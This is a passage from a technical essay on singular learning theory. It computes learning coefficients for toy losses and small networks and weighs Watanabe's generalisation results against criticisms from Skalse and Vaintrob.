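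The learning coefficient is smaller still where the loss is flat to higher order. The loss w⁴ is below ε on an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4, and for w⁶, λ = 1/6. So 2λ, often called the effective number of parameters, need not be a whole number. Murfet and colleagues admit that this "may be disconcerting" but argue that no other count of effective parameters makes geometric sense.

Now take w₁²w₂⁴ on the square where both weights run from −1 to 1. The loss is below ε when |w₁|·w₂² is below √ε. If |w₂| is less than ε^(1/4), every w₁ in the square qualifies. Otherwise w₁ must lie in a strip of width 2√ε/w₂². Adding up these widths gives

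V(ε) = 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2)

The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. At ε = 10⁻⁸ the low-loss region covers about 2% of the square, compared with less than a hundred-millionth for w₁² + w₂².

The minimum set of w₁²w₂⁴ is a pair of crossing lines, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0, and λ is 1/4 where they cross. λ is also 1/4 at w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0, well away from the crossing, where the loss is about w₂⁴. On the other line, at w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1, the loss is about w₁² and λ is 1/2. The low value at the crossing therefore comes from the flatter loss around the line w₂ = 0, not from the crossing itself.

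### Does a crossing lower the learning coefficient?

The loss w₁²w₂² is a cleaner test because its two valleys are equally curved. Up to a constant factor, it is also the loss of the two-weight tanh network near the origin when the true function is zero. On the same square, the low-loss area is

V(ε) = 4ε^(1/2) + 2ε^(1/2) · ln(1/ε)

As Levine points out, the exponent is 1/2 and a logarithm appears, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Levine compares this λ with the value of 1 for a regular two-weight model, but for the intersecting-valleys heuristic, the relevant comparison is with the rest of the valley floor. At any other point on either line, the loss rises quadratically across the valley and is level along it, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1, so the crossing has a higher m but the same λ.

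With ε = 10⁻⁶, a box extending 0.1 in each direction around the crossing contains about 33 times as much low-loss area as an equal box around w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1. With ε = 10⁻⁸, it contains about 56 times as much. The ratio keeps growing as ε shrinks, but only logarithmically, so a difference in λ would eventually outweigh it. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, therefore ranks points by λ first and uses m only to break ties.

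The logarithm can still bias estimates of λ made at a practical tolerance. Halving ε from 10⁻⁶ takes about 0.44 extra bits over the whole square, not 0.5, so the crossing looks more degenerate than its true λ implies.

λ does fall when three lines pass through one point. The loss (w₁w₂(w₁ + w₂))² is zero on the lines w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0 and w₁ = −w₂. Doubling both weights multiplies this loss by 64 and areas by 4, so the low-loss patch around the origin has an area proportional to ε^(2/6), or ε^(1/3). The strips along the lines have areas proportional to ε^(1/2), which is much smaller when ε is small. So λ = 1/3 and m = 1 at the origin, compared with λ = 1/2 elsewhere on the lines.

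By the same argument, two lines are a borderline case because the patch around the origin has an area of order ε^(1/2), the same order as the strips, and this produces the logarithm. For N ≥ 3 lines through a point, λ is 1/N. Kosta and Windisch (2024), in *Classification of real hyperplane singularities by real log canonical thresholds*, derived formulas for λ and m that cover any such arrangement of lines, planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents, even when some are repeated.

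λ can also be lower where a valley has a sharp point, or cusp, even if it crosses no other valley. The loss (w₁² − w₂³)² is zero on a single curve with a cusp at the origin. The low-loss patch there is about ε^(1/4) wide in w₁ and ε^(1/6) wide in w₂, so λ = 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12, slightly below the 1/2 found elsewhere on the curve. *The minimal log discrepancy* gives an exponent of 5/6 for the unsquared expression w₁² − w₂³, and squaring a function halves its exponent, which also gives 5/12.

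As in all these examples, λ at a point is never higher than at minima sufficiently close to it, so a singular point is at least as degenerate as those minima. Any ball around the point contains smaller balls around those minima, so its low-loss volume is at least as large as that of the smaller balls and can't shrink with a higher exponent. Lin proved the stronger result that λ for a whole region equals the lowest λ at any point in it.

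The popular claim about networks "near" singular points has a definite meaning only when it specifies a tolerance ε. In the three-line example, λ is 1/2 at w₁ = 0.1, w₂ = 0, as it is at points much farther out. But near that point the loss is about 0.0001·w₂², so the low-loss strip is separate from the patch around the origin only when ε is well below 10⁻⁶. At larger tolerances the two merge, and the point behaves as if it were at the crossing.

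### Two valleys in ten dimensions

To check Skalse's count of eight effective parameters where two valley floors cross in ten dimensions, take the loss

w₁²w₂² + w₃² + w₄² + … + w₁₀²

The loss is minimised on two lines that cross at the origin. Lin proved that when a loss is a sum of terms that share no weights, its λ is the sum of the terms' λs. The first term contributes 1/2 and the eight squares contribute 1/2 each, so λ = 9/2 and 2λ = 9. λ is the same everywhere else on the two lines, but m rises from 1 to 2 at the origin.

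In Murfet's example, if the loss is quadratic in the other directions, 2λ is 8 only on the plane of minima, where two weights can move freely at the same time.

Real networks can have less symmetrical crossings. In the earlier network with two tanh units and the true function α·tanh(βx), the idle-unit valley (a₂ = 0, with b₂ free) meets the duplicate-unit valley (b₁ = b₂ = β, with a₁ + a₂ = α). Suppose α and β are not zero. Close to the meeting point, we can use four new coordinates:

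- p = a₁ + a₂ − α
- q = a₁(b₁ − β) + a₂(b₂ − β)
- s = a₂
- v = b₂ − β

Expanding each tanh around the incoming weight β shows that the loss always lies between two positive multiples of p² + q² + s²v⁴, so by another of Lin's results it has the same λ and m as that expression. The last term has the same form as w₁²w₂⁴, so at the crossing λ = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 5/4. Close to the crossing, λ is 3/2 along the idle-unit valley and 5/4 along the duplicate-unit valley. A regular model with four weights would have λ = 2.

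The crossing is more degenerate than one valley and as degenerate as the other. Duplicate units lower λ because moving their incoming weights in opposite directions, in the right proportion, changes the network's output only to second order, and therefore the loss only to fourth order. The network computes the same function at every point on both valley floors, although λ differs between the valleys.

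### Untangling a singularity

Most losses are not simple products or sums of powers. Resolution of singularities is a method for changing coordinates so that, near every point, a complicated loss becomes a product of powers of the new coordinates multiplied by a factor that is never zero. Each step replaces a singular point with all the directions in which you could leave it. For example, three lines through the origin have different slopes, so making slope a coordinate separates them. The loss may still be complicated after one step, but you can repeat the process. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that a suitable sequence of steps always exists for the functions considered here.

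For the three-line loss, set w₁ = u and w₂ = uv, so that v is the slope. The loss becomes u⁶v²(1 + v)². The change of coordinates also distorts area, so a small area in the new coordinates has to be multiplied by |u| to give the original area. *The Local Learning Coefficient* states Watanabe's general rule. If the loss contains the factor u^(2k) and the area correction contains u^h, then that coordinate gives the value

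(h + 1) / 2k

and λ is the smallest value from any coordinate. Here u gives (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3, while v and 1 + v each give 1/2, so λ = 1/3. (The line w₁ = 0 has infinite slope and needs a second set of coordinates with the roles of the weights swapped, but this doesn't change the answer.) The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates at any one point that tie for the smallest value. Since h and k are whole numbers, λ is always a fraction.

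Watanabe's original definition uses a different calculation, which the blog post *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* describes in an appendix. You raise the loss to a power z, integrate over the weights, and find the largest z at which the result becomes infinite. This value is −λ. For w² on the interval from −1 to 1, the integral is 2/(2z + 1), which becomes infinite at z = −1/2, so λ = 1/2. For w₁²w₂², the integral is the square of this expression, so the value −1/2 occurs twice and m = 2.

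You can often use a graphical shortcut instead. You write the loss as a polynomial and plot the exponents of each term, so that w₁²w₂⁴ goes at (2, 4). You then shade everything above and to the right of the points, fill in any dents to make the region convex, and follow the diagonal from the origin until it enters the region at a point (t, t). Lin showed that λ is at most 1/t, and equal to it under a condition on the polynomial's coefficients. For w₁²w₂⁴ the diagonal enters at (4, 4), giving 1/4. For the plain crossing it enters exactly at the corner (2, 2), and in *Marginal likelihood and model selection for Gaussian latent tree and forest models* (2014) the same kind of corner gives m = 2. The condition fails for (w₁ − w₂)², where the shortcut gives 1 but the true λ is 1/2, because the terms cancel along the line w₁ = w₂.

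### Why the choice of coordinates doesn't matter

λ and m stay the same when the weights are described in new coordinates, provided the conversion is smooth in both directions. In a small region, such a conversion multiplies volumes by factors between two positive constants, c₁ and c₂, so the new volume of low-loss weights is between c₁V(ε) and c₂V(ε). Constant factors don't affect how fast the volume shrinks as ε approaches 0, which is what λ and m describe.

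The coefficient λ therefore avoids the rescaling objection to curvature. For the ReLU example with loss ¼(ab − 2)², λ is 1/2 at every point on the curve ab = 2, including the two points where the Hessian's traces were 2.5 and 50.02. As *The Local Learning Coefficient* notes, the argument holds only in the limit of small ε, and rescaling can still change the volume at any fixed tolerance.

The conversion has to be smooth in both directions. Replacing w with v³ turns the loss w² into v⁶ and lowers λ from 1/2 to 1/6, although the model can represent exactly the same functions. The inverse, a cube root, is infinitely steep at zero, so it isn't smooth there. λ therefore depends on how the model's designer chose to map weights to functions, though not on how we label a given set of weights.

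λ can also depend on which weights the model allows. Lin's calculation for w₁w₂² implies that, for the loss w₁²w₂⁴, λ at the origin is 1/4 if the weights are restricted to 0 ≤ w₂ ≤ w₁, but 1/3 if they are restricted to 0 ≤ w₁ ≤ w₂. The second restriction excludes the flatter valley, w₂ = 0, except at the origin.

### What a Hessian misses

Researchers usually estimate the volume of a loss basin by approximating the loss with a quadratic that has the same Hessian. The Laplace approximation uses this quadratic to approximate the Bayesian posterior as a Gaussian. Under the quadratic, the basin is an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to one over the square root of the Hessian's determinant. If any eigenvalue is zero, the determinant is zero and the volume is infinite.

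One common fix is to ignore the zero eigenvalues and estimate λ as half the number of non-zero ones. Another is to add a small constant to every eigenvalue, which makes every direction quadratic and the estimate d/2 again. The table compares both estimates with the true λ at the singular point or minimum in each example.

| Loss | Half the non-zero eigenvalues | True λ | Half the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
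| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (w₁² − w₂³)² | 0 | 5/12 | 1 |
| (w₁w₂(w₁ + w₂))² | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Two-unit tanh network | 1 | 5/4 | 2 |
| w₁²w₂² + w₃² + … + w₁₀² | 4 | 9/2 | 5 |

Both repairs are correct for the regular loss in the first row and wrong for all the others. Four of the two-weight losses have an all-zero Hessian, so nothing computed from it can distinguish them. *DSLT 1* makes the same point with an example where counting non-zero eigenvalues gives zero effective dimensions, even though the loss is not constant. In the last row, the Hessian has eight non-zero eigenvalues, the same number Skalse's account gives for the crossing. A zero eigenvalue shows only that the loss has no quadratic term in that direction. The loss might be constant, rise with the fourth power, or rise only when another weight also changes.

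The eigenvalues do bound λ. At a minimum of the loss, each direction with zero curvature adds at most 1/4, because the loss can rise no faster than the fourth power in that direction. With eight non-zero eigenvalues out of ten, λ must be between 4, for a flat plane of minima, and 4.5, for a simple crossing.

The Hessian count is exact where the flat directions are perfectly level and the rest are quadratic. Even there, a measure based on the volume at a single tolerance can give different answers for the same network when the tolerance changes. Murfet and colleagues show this for Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's measure, which compares the low-loss volume with a standard volume proportional to ε^(d/2), where ε is the tolerance and d is the number of weights. With ten weights and eight curved directions, the low-loss volume is proportional to ε⁴ and the standard volume to ε⁵. Tightening the tolerance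 from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ then lowers the measure by about 4.6, whatever the curvature.

Murfet and colleagues also tested the Laplace approximation on small networks. They trained the early layers normally, then used approximate Bayesian averaging for the last one or two layers. The Laplace versions had at least ten times the generalisation error of the other methods, which included sampling from the posterior directly. Degeneracy may not be the only reason, since they had expected the approximation to be valid when applied only to the last layer.

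In *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, Hoogland warns against adding a constant to make a Hessian invertible, but still expects small eigenvalues to be a useful rough guide to how well a particular network generalises. This is compatible with the examples here, because small eigenvalues show that a network's weights can change with little effect on the loss, but not how much they can change. Computing λ exactly requires a resolution of singularities, which is practical only for small or specially structured models, so researchers estimate λ for large networks by sampling nearby weights.

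## What has been proved about singular points and generalisation?

In Bayesian learning, the learning coefficient determines how fast predictions approach the best that the model allows. Watanabe's proof starts from the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model, averaged over its prior, assigns to the whole training set. Unless stated otherwise, loss in this section means minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the observed data.

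### The free energy formula

For n training examples, the free energy is

F = n·L + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded

Here L is the average training loss at a weight setting w* that minimises the population loss, λ is the lowest learning coefficient among all such settings the prior allows, and m is the multiplicity of λ.

The volume formula explains the term λ log n. Suppose a weight setting has a population loss K above the minimum. It then makes the training data less probable than w* does by a factor of roughly e^(−nK). This factor is close to 1 when K is well below 1/n and close to zero when K is well above it. The average over the prior is therefore roughly proportional to the volume of weight settings with K below 1/n, which is

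V(1/n) ≈ c · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1)

The negative logarithm of this volume is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant. A full proof must also control the random differences between training loss and population loss. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, explains that these differences are badly behaved near a singular point until a resolution of singularities simplifies the geometry there.

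In a regular model with d weights, λ is d/2 and the first two terms become the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for choosing between models. Murfet and colleagues point out that BIC would almost never select a large neural network, because its penalty is ½ log n for every weight. With n = 10,000 examples, the penalty for a regular model with 1,000 weights is 500 × 9.21, or about 4,605. For a singular network of the same size with λ = 50, the penalty is about 460.

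### One more example

To predict example n + 1, a Bayesian learner divides the probability of all n + 1 examples by the probability of the first n. The loss on the new example is therefore the increase in free energy:

expected loss on new data = E[F(n + 1)] − E[F(n)]

The first term of the formula contributes the population loss at w*. The second contributes λ log(n + 1) − λ log n, which is about λ/n. The expected Bayes generalisation error is therefore about λ/n if some weight setting reproduces the true distribution. Otherwise, λ/n is the expected excess over the best loss the model can reach.

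With 10,000 examples, a model with λ = 50 has an expected error of 0.005, which means its prediction typically gives new data about 0.5% less probability than the true distribution does. A model with λ = 500 has an expected error of 0.05, which means about 5% less probability. It would need 100,000 examples to reduce its expected error to 0.005.

The subtraction is not quite a proof, because a remainder can stay bounded and still change by more than 1/n when one example is added. Watanabe derives λ/n separately, from the shape of the posterior. The result is an average over training sets. The generalisation error for any one training set includes a random term of the same order, so the model with the lower λ can still do worse.

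Subtracting the multiplicity terms suggests that a higher m lowers the error by about (m − 1)/(n log n). In the two-weight tanh network with a true function of zero, the crossing raises m from 1 to 2 and leaves λ at 1/2. At n = 10,000 this lowers the expected error from 0.00005 to about 0.00004, and the relative reduction shrinks as n grows.

### What the theorem assumes

The standard form of the theorem has six conditions:

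- The examples are independent draws from one distribution, and the new data come from that distribution too. This excludes changes in the data between training and use.
- The population loss is analytic and the weights stay within a bounded region. Some ReLU networks fail this condition, although Watanabe notes that an analytic function multiplied by a positive one is good enough.
- The prior density is positive at the best weight settings. This excludes Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice computed from the Fisher information matrix, which is zero at singular points. With that prior λ is at least d/2, so the advantage of a singular model disappears.
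- Some weight setting reproduces the true distribution exactly, or the model meets a weaker condition called relatively finite variance.
- The learner averages over the exact posterior. This excludes a single network trained by SGD. It also excludes variational methods, which replace the posterior with a simpler distribution and have a different coefficient of log n.
- The number of examples goes to infinity while the network stays the same size. This excludes enlarging the network along with the dataset.

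The fourth condition, relatively finite variance, is the hardest to meet with real data. It concerns the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that w* and another weight setting w give to an example. The average of this logarithm is K(w), and the average of its square must be at most a constant times K(w). Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, notes that all the best weight settings must therefore give the same distribution.

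Otherwise, chance can have more influence than degeneracy on which parameter setting gets most of the posterior. Suppose a coin is fair, but the model allows only a 40% or a 60% chance of heads. Both settings have the same population loss, but they give different predictions. After 10,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the two settings' total losses typically differ by about 40. With that many flips, a difference of 1 in λ changes the free energy by only 9.2.

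Watanabe says the condition always holds when the model is regular or can reproduce the true distribution, but may fail when the model is singular and cannot reproduce it. Neural networks trained on real data are usually in the latter case, so applying the formula to them needs a separate justification.

### Averages and single networks

A single best-fitting weight setting has an expected error of C/n, and Murfet and colleagues report that C is generally greater than λ in singular models. (The most probable setting under the posterior also has an error of this form, with a different C.) In regular models, C and λ are both d/2.

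C is larger because a singular model can fit noise in more ways. Watanabe's formula for C takes the maximum of a random noise term over the whole set of minima, after resolving that set's singularities. On average, the best fit's training loss is C/n lower than that of w*, and its loss on new data is C/n higher.

The network a·tanh(bx) is an example, with a true function of zero and standard normal inputs and noise. If b is fixed at 1, a is the only parameter, the model is regular, and λ and C are both 1/2. If b can vary, λ is still 1/2, but the fitting procedure can use whichever b makes the curve follow the noise most closely. When b is near zero the curve is almost a straight line, and when b is very large it is almost a step. Taking the better of these two shapes raises C to about 0.69, and including the shapes in between can only raise it further. Letting b vary therefore leaves the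 Bayesian average's error unchanged to leading order, but increases the best-fit network's error by at least 38%.

In Murfet and colleagues' small networks, even averaging over only the last layer or two gave better predictions than a single weight setting.

The Gibbs error is an intermediate case between the full average and the best fit. It is the expected error of one network drawn at random from the posterior, and it depends on the singular fluctuation ν, which measures how much the networks in the posterior disagree. For each of the n training examples, you take the variance of its log probability across the posterior, then add up these variances and halve the total. ν is the average result as n goes to infinity. Watanabe's *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* (2009) gives the Bayes and Gibbs formulas in the table, which shows the expected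 excess over the population loss at w*. The last column applies when the model can reproduce the truth, in which case ν = d/2.

| Prediction | Data | Singular model | Regular model with d weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian average | New | λ/n | d/2n |
| Bayesian average | Training | (λ − 2ν)/n | −d/2n |
| One network from the posterior | New | (λ + ν)/n | d/n |
| One network from the posterior | Training | (λ − ν)/n | 0 |
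| Best-fitting network | New | C/n | d/2n |
| Best-fitting network | Training | −C/n | −d/2n |

The generalisation gap is 2ν/n for both the Bayesian average and the Gibbs network, and does not depend on λ. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* uses this to estimate the gap from the difference between the Bayes and Gibbs training errors, which does not require knowing the true distribution.

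In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet treated the ordinary test error of a trained network as roughly a Gibbs error. If that is right, λ alone cannot rank models by test error, because Gibbs error also depends on ν. For example, a model with λ = 50 and ν = 50 would have a Gibbs error of 100/n. A model with λ = 40 and ν = 80 would have a lower Bayes error but a higher Gibbs error, 120/n.

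### The same function at every point

When the model can reproduce the truth, every point in the minimum set computes the true function, so a network at a singular point is no better than one elsewhere in the set. Singular points affect the theorem through the volume of almost correct weight settings near them. For example, the loss (w₁w₂(w₁ + w₂))² is zero on three lines that cross at the origin, where λ is 1/3, and λ is 1/2 elsewhere on the lines. The Bayes error is about 1/(3n) if the prior includes the origin and about 1/(2n) if it excludes a small disc around the origin. Including the disc lowers the error because it contains many almost correct weight settings, which help the posterior concentrate on good predictions with less data.

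The theorem therefore gives no reason to move a trained network along a valley towards a crossing. To compare networks that compute different functions, we need a local version of the free energy formula.

### Trading loss against degeneracy

Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, divides the weight space into regions and applies the formula to each one separately. If L is now the lowest population loss in a region and λ is the learning coefficient there, the region's free energy is approximately

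n·L + λ log n + c

where c collects the smaller terms. A region's share of the posterior is proportional to e raised to minus its free energy, so the region with the lowest free energy contains most of the posterior.

The loss term grows in proportion to n, and the degeneracy term only in proportion to log n. At n = 10,000, lowering λ by 1 makes up for an extra loss of 0.0009 per example. At n = 1,000,000, it makes up for only 0.000014. With enough data, the posterior moves to the solution with the lower loss even if it is less degenerate, so degeneracy has a lasting effect only between solutions with exactly equal loss.

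### Five corners or six

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tests this trade-off in a network small enough to analyse by hand. The network compresses six input features into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct all six from them. Only one feature is active at a time. Each feature has an arrow in a plane, and in good solutions the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. The 5-gon represents five of the features, and the 6-gon represents all six.

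| Solution | Learning coefficient λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The 5⁺-gon is a 5-gon with a particular positive bias on the output for the ignored feature. It has the same λ as the 6-gon but a 28% higher loss, so λ can't be used to rank the two solutions.

The network has 18 weights, including biases. Rotating a 6-gon doesn't change the loss, so only 17 directions matter and λ = 17/2. In a 5-gon, the ignored feature's two arrow coordinates and its bias can also vary without changing the loss, so λ = 14/2. No valleys cross at either solution. Apart from the symmetries of the network, the loss is quadratic in some directions and flat in the rest. The 5-gon has a lower λ because it has more free directions.

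The two free energies are equal when

n · (0.06874 − 0.04819) = (8.5 − 7) · log n

or n ≈ 445. With fewer examples the formula favours the more degenerate 5-gon, and with more it favours the 6-gon. Chen and colleagues also included a constant for the prior, which gives less probability to the 6-gon's larger weights. This moves the predicted switch to 601 examples. When they sampled from the posterior, using ten training sets at each size, they saw the switch between 600 and 700.

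The formula matches the sampling result only if the sampler used the full squared error. The losses in the table are average squared errors, but the probability model stated in the paper uses half the squared error. Using half moves the predicted switch to about 1,010 examples without the constant and 1,320 with it.

The region with the most posterior probability does not always predict best, as Watanabe also notes. Applying the λ/n result within each region, with the same losses, gives expected losses on new data of 0.06874 + 7/n for the 5-gon and 0.04819 + 8.5/n for the 6-gon. These are equal at n = 73, though this figure is rough because 73 examples is very few for a large-sample formula. Between about 73 and 445 examples, most of the posterior is on the 5-gon even though the 6-gon would give better predictions. The posterior's penalty is λ log n, whereas λ adds only λ to the expected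 loss multiplied by n, so a strong Bayesian bias towards degenerate solutions can make predictions worse.

Chen and colleagues also trained the network by SGD on 1,000 examples, starting near a square arrangement of arrows. The loss stayed level for long periods between sudden drops, and the level stretches matched the polygon solutions. At each drop in training and test loss, the estimated learning coefficient rose, meaning the network became less degenerate. This shows that high degeneracy is not a sign of good performance by itself, though it doesn't refute the practical form of the heuristic, which compares networks with similar training loss.

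They proposed that every such jump during training has a matching jump in the posterior as the sample size grows. Their calculations supported this for most of the jumps they saw and were inconclusive for two. The reverse did not hold in their runs, where SGD never moved from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, although the sampled posterior had made that switch by 1,000 examples. They suggest that the move may be possible for SGD but very unlikely at any one step.

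### Coefficients known exactly

Mathematicians have worked out λ for several model families by resolving their singularities. Watanabe's 2024 list includes some neural networks with one hidden layer, convolutional ReLU networks with and without skip connections, mixtures of normal distributions, matrix factorisation, Boltzmann machines and hidden Markov models, but no transformers.

The most complete result for deep networks is Aoyagi's formula for the learning coefficient of deep linear networks. These networks have no activation functions, so they multiply the input by one weight matrix after another. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the loss landscape has many of the redundancies found in nonlinear deep networks. The coefficient depends on the layer widths and on the rank of the true matrix, which is the number of independent directions in its output.

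The table gives the formula's values for networks without biases and with ten units in every layer, including the input and output. The true matrix either has full rank (10) or is zero.

| Weight matrices | Weights | Half the weights | λ, full rank | λ, zero matrix | m, zero matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 37.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 27.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 27.5 | 901 |

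When the true matrix has full rank, λ is always 50, half the number of entries in a ten-by-ten matrix. Extra layers add thousands of weights without raising λ. These models can therefore have many weights without a large Bayes error, as long as there is enough data for the formula to apply.

Aoyagi also studies ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Aoyagi divides the inputs into regions according to which units are active, since the network is linear within each region, and removes any unit that is inactive on all possible inputs, since it has no effect on the output. Aoyagi also extends the results to networks with a softmax output, the usual choice for classification.

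### Does the infinite-data limit miss the puzzle?

Skalse's objection is that good generalisation with unlimited data was never mysterious. Classical learning theory already guarantees it for any method that minimises training error over a class of functions with finite VC dimension, a measure of how many examples the class can label in every possible way. The puzzle is why a network with, say, 500,000 weights does well after only 50,000 examples, when many functions that fit those examples would do badly. Skalse argues that the answer must come from the prior and the parameter-function map, and that the general theorems leave out the details of both. (Skalse's polynomial example, in which the more degenerate solution is the more complicated function, is a separate objection.)

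One commenter replied that real networks perform far better than the classical bounds guarantee, and Skalse agreed that these bounds don't explain learning from small datasets. The λ/n result is more informative because it gives the actual rate for a particular model and true distribution, whereas the classical bounds cover the worst case. But it gives that rate in the same limit of large datasets, so it doesn't answer the objection about small ones.

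Murfet replied that experiments have to show whether a large-sample formula works at a given sample size, and cited as encouraging evidence how well the free energy formula had worked at relatively small sample sizes in Chen and colleagues' experiments. However, their network had 18 weights and the switch came after about 600 examples, or more than 30 examples per weight. Skalse's case has one example for every ten weights. The experiment shows that the formula can work with hundreds of examples, but not whether it works when there are more weights than examples.

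Skalse also doubts that crossings dominate the posterior in practice. Even for an analytic loss, they can need an enormous amount of data to dominate. For example, if the loss is w₁²w₂² on the square from −1 to 1, a box extending 0.1 in each direction from the crossing covers 1% of the square. With n examples, the box contains about 42% of the area where the loss is below 1/n when n is a million, and only 69% when n is a trillion.

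Vaintrob makes a more technical version of the objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (2025). The theorem assumes that the number of weights stays fixed as the number of examples, n, grows, but real networks have so many weights that the approximation error could be enormous at any realistic n. Vaintrob argues that, in the worst case, the number of examples needed for a guarantee grows exponentially with some power of the number of weights.

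For the linear network with 100 weight matrices and a true matrix of zero, Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 27.5 and m = 901. At n = 10,000, λ log n is about 253, but (m − 1) log log n is about 1,998. Without its remainder, the formula would therefore give an expected free energy about 1,745 below that of the true distribution, which is impossible because no model can have a lower expected free energy than the true distribution. The bounded remainder must be at least about 1,745 to make up the difference, even though the other terms are supposed to dominate it. λ log n is the larger of those two terms only when n exceeds about 10⁷³. This is an extreme case, since m is 1 when the true matrix has full rank, but it shows that knowing λ exactly may reveal little about a network trained on a realistic amount of data.

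Vaintrob's other concern is that the theorem needs exact singularities, which small changes to the true function can destroy. If the true function in the two-weight network is 0.01·tanh(x) instead of zero, the crossing valleys disappear, leaving two isolated minima, and λ jumps from 1/2 to 1. But the population loss of the zero function is only about 0.00002 above the minimum, so it takes about n = 50,000 samples to distinguish the two functions reliably. With much less data, the posterior looks much as it would if the valleys still crossed, so the idealised model's λ of 1/2 is a good guide and the exact value of 1 is misleading.

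However, the idealised model is not always accurate. Vaintrob considers two matrices trained so that their product matches a given weight matrix. This problem is singular in the relevant way when some of the target's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions, are exactly zero. In real networks, most of these values shrink gradually, with no clear gap between large and small. Vaintrob reports that treating the small ones as zero in that case gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy. Another example is a network that learns modular addition, where the leading part of the free energy comes from the distribution of weights across many neurons rather than from the neighbourhood of any singular point.

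Vaintrob does not conclude that the theory always fails at realistic sample sizes. Worst-case errors are often much larger than typical ones, and quantities such as the estimated learning coefficient can be useful to measure even where the asymptotic formula is wrong. The question is which networks and sample sizes the formula describes.

*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses the learning coefficient to develop bounds that hold at finite n, rather than only as n goes to infinity. Like the PAC-Bayes bounds for flat minima, these are upper limits on the error of randomly drawn weights. They would explain the performance of a large network only if their other terms were also small at the sample sizes used in practice.

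## Do more singular points represent simpler functions?

Watanabe's theorem connects the learning coefficient λ directly to the Bayes generalisation error, without mentioning simplicity. The popular heuristic takes a longer route. In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse quotes a chain from Hoogland's post: "Complex Singularities ⟺ Fewer Parameters ⟺ Simpler Functions ⟺ Better Generalization". The link between complex singularities and fewer parameters is almost a definition, since 2λ is the effective number of parameters. The rest of the chain makes two real claims:

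- A weight setting with fewer effective parameters computes a simpler function.
- A simpler function makes fewer mistakes on new data.

The chain's arrows point both ways, so it also includes the converse of each claim. It is fairly easy to prove that some simple functions have a low λ, but the heuristic works only if a low λ implies a simple function.

### Small networks inside larger ones

When a smaller network could compute the same function, the spare hidden units leave some weights free to vary without changing that function, which lowers λ. The table shows how far λ falls in the earlier network with two tanh units and no biases, a₁tanh(b₁x) + a₂tanh(b₂x).

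| True function | Units needed | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| α·tanh(βx) | 1 | 5/4 |
| α₁tanh(β₁x) + α₂tanh(β₂x) | 2 | 2 |

The value 5/4 comes from the earlier calculation with duplicate units, and 2 is the regular value for four weights. For the zero function, λ is lowest where both incoming weights are zero. If you set b₁ = u, b₂ = uv and a₁ + a₂v = u²t, the loss contains the factor u⁶ and the volume correction is |u|³. The rule for resolved singularities then gives λ = (3 + 1)/6 = 2/3. The expected Bayes error is therefore three times as large when the true function needs both units as when it is zero.

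This pattern has a general explanation. Suppose a network computes the true function whenever k of its weights have certain values, whatever the other weights are. If the loss is smooth, it rises no faster than the square of the distance from those values, so λ is at most k/2. A function that needs only a small part of the network therefore always has a low λ. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) sketches a similar connection between λ and program length for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A machine with fewer states and symbols has a shorter program.

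One commenter on Skalse's post used this reasoning to argue that networks are biased towards simplicity. If a network with three hidden units generated the data, a model with four units has a spare one, so its λ is lower than if the data required all four. Skalse replied that this seems to assume that neural networks' bias matches the world. The commenter answered that it assumes only that small networks describe the world well. Skalse considered these assumptions equivalent, given that networks favour functions that small networks can compute, and thought this premise was not too hard to justify.

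Murfet and colleagues tried to measure the effect in a network with two inputs, five ReLU units and 21 weights. Their true functions were networks with three, four or five units arranged symmetrically around the origin. They estimated λ from 1,000 examples and repeated the experiment with SiLU, a smooth activation function that closely resembles ReLU at the setting they used. The last column of the table gives a direct count for the ReLU network.

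| Units in the true function | Estimated λ, ReLU (standard deviation) | Estimated λ, SiLU (standard deviation) | λ by counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.526 (0.027) | 0.522 (0.026) | 5 |
| 4 | 0.540 (0.025) | 0.539 (0.021) | 6.5 |
| 5 | 0.555 (0.002) | 0.556 (0.021) | 8 |

The estimates rise in the predicted order, but the whole rise is only about 0.03, roughly one standard deviation in most rows.

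The count gives the same order with much larger differences. If a ReLU unit is off for every possible input, its weights can vary freely, so spare units add nothing to λ. Each needed unit has four weights, but rescaling makes one direction redundant, leaving three. The output's adjustable constant adds one more direction. With k needed units, the loss therefore rises quadratically in 3k + 1 directions, and λ = (3k + 1)/2.

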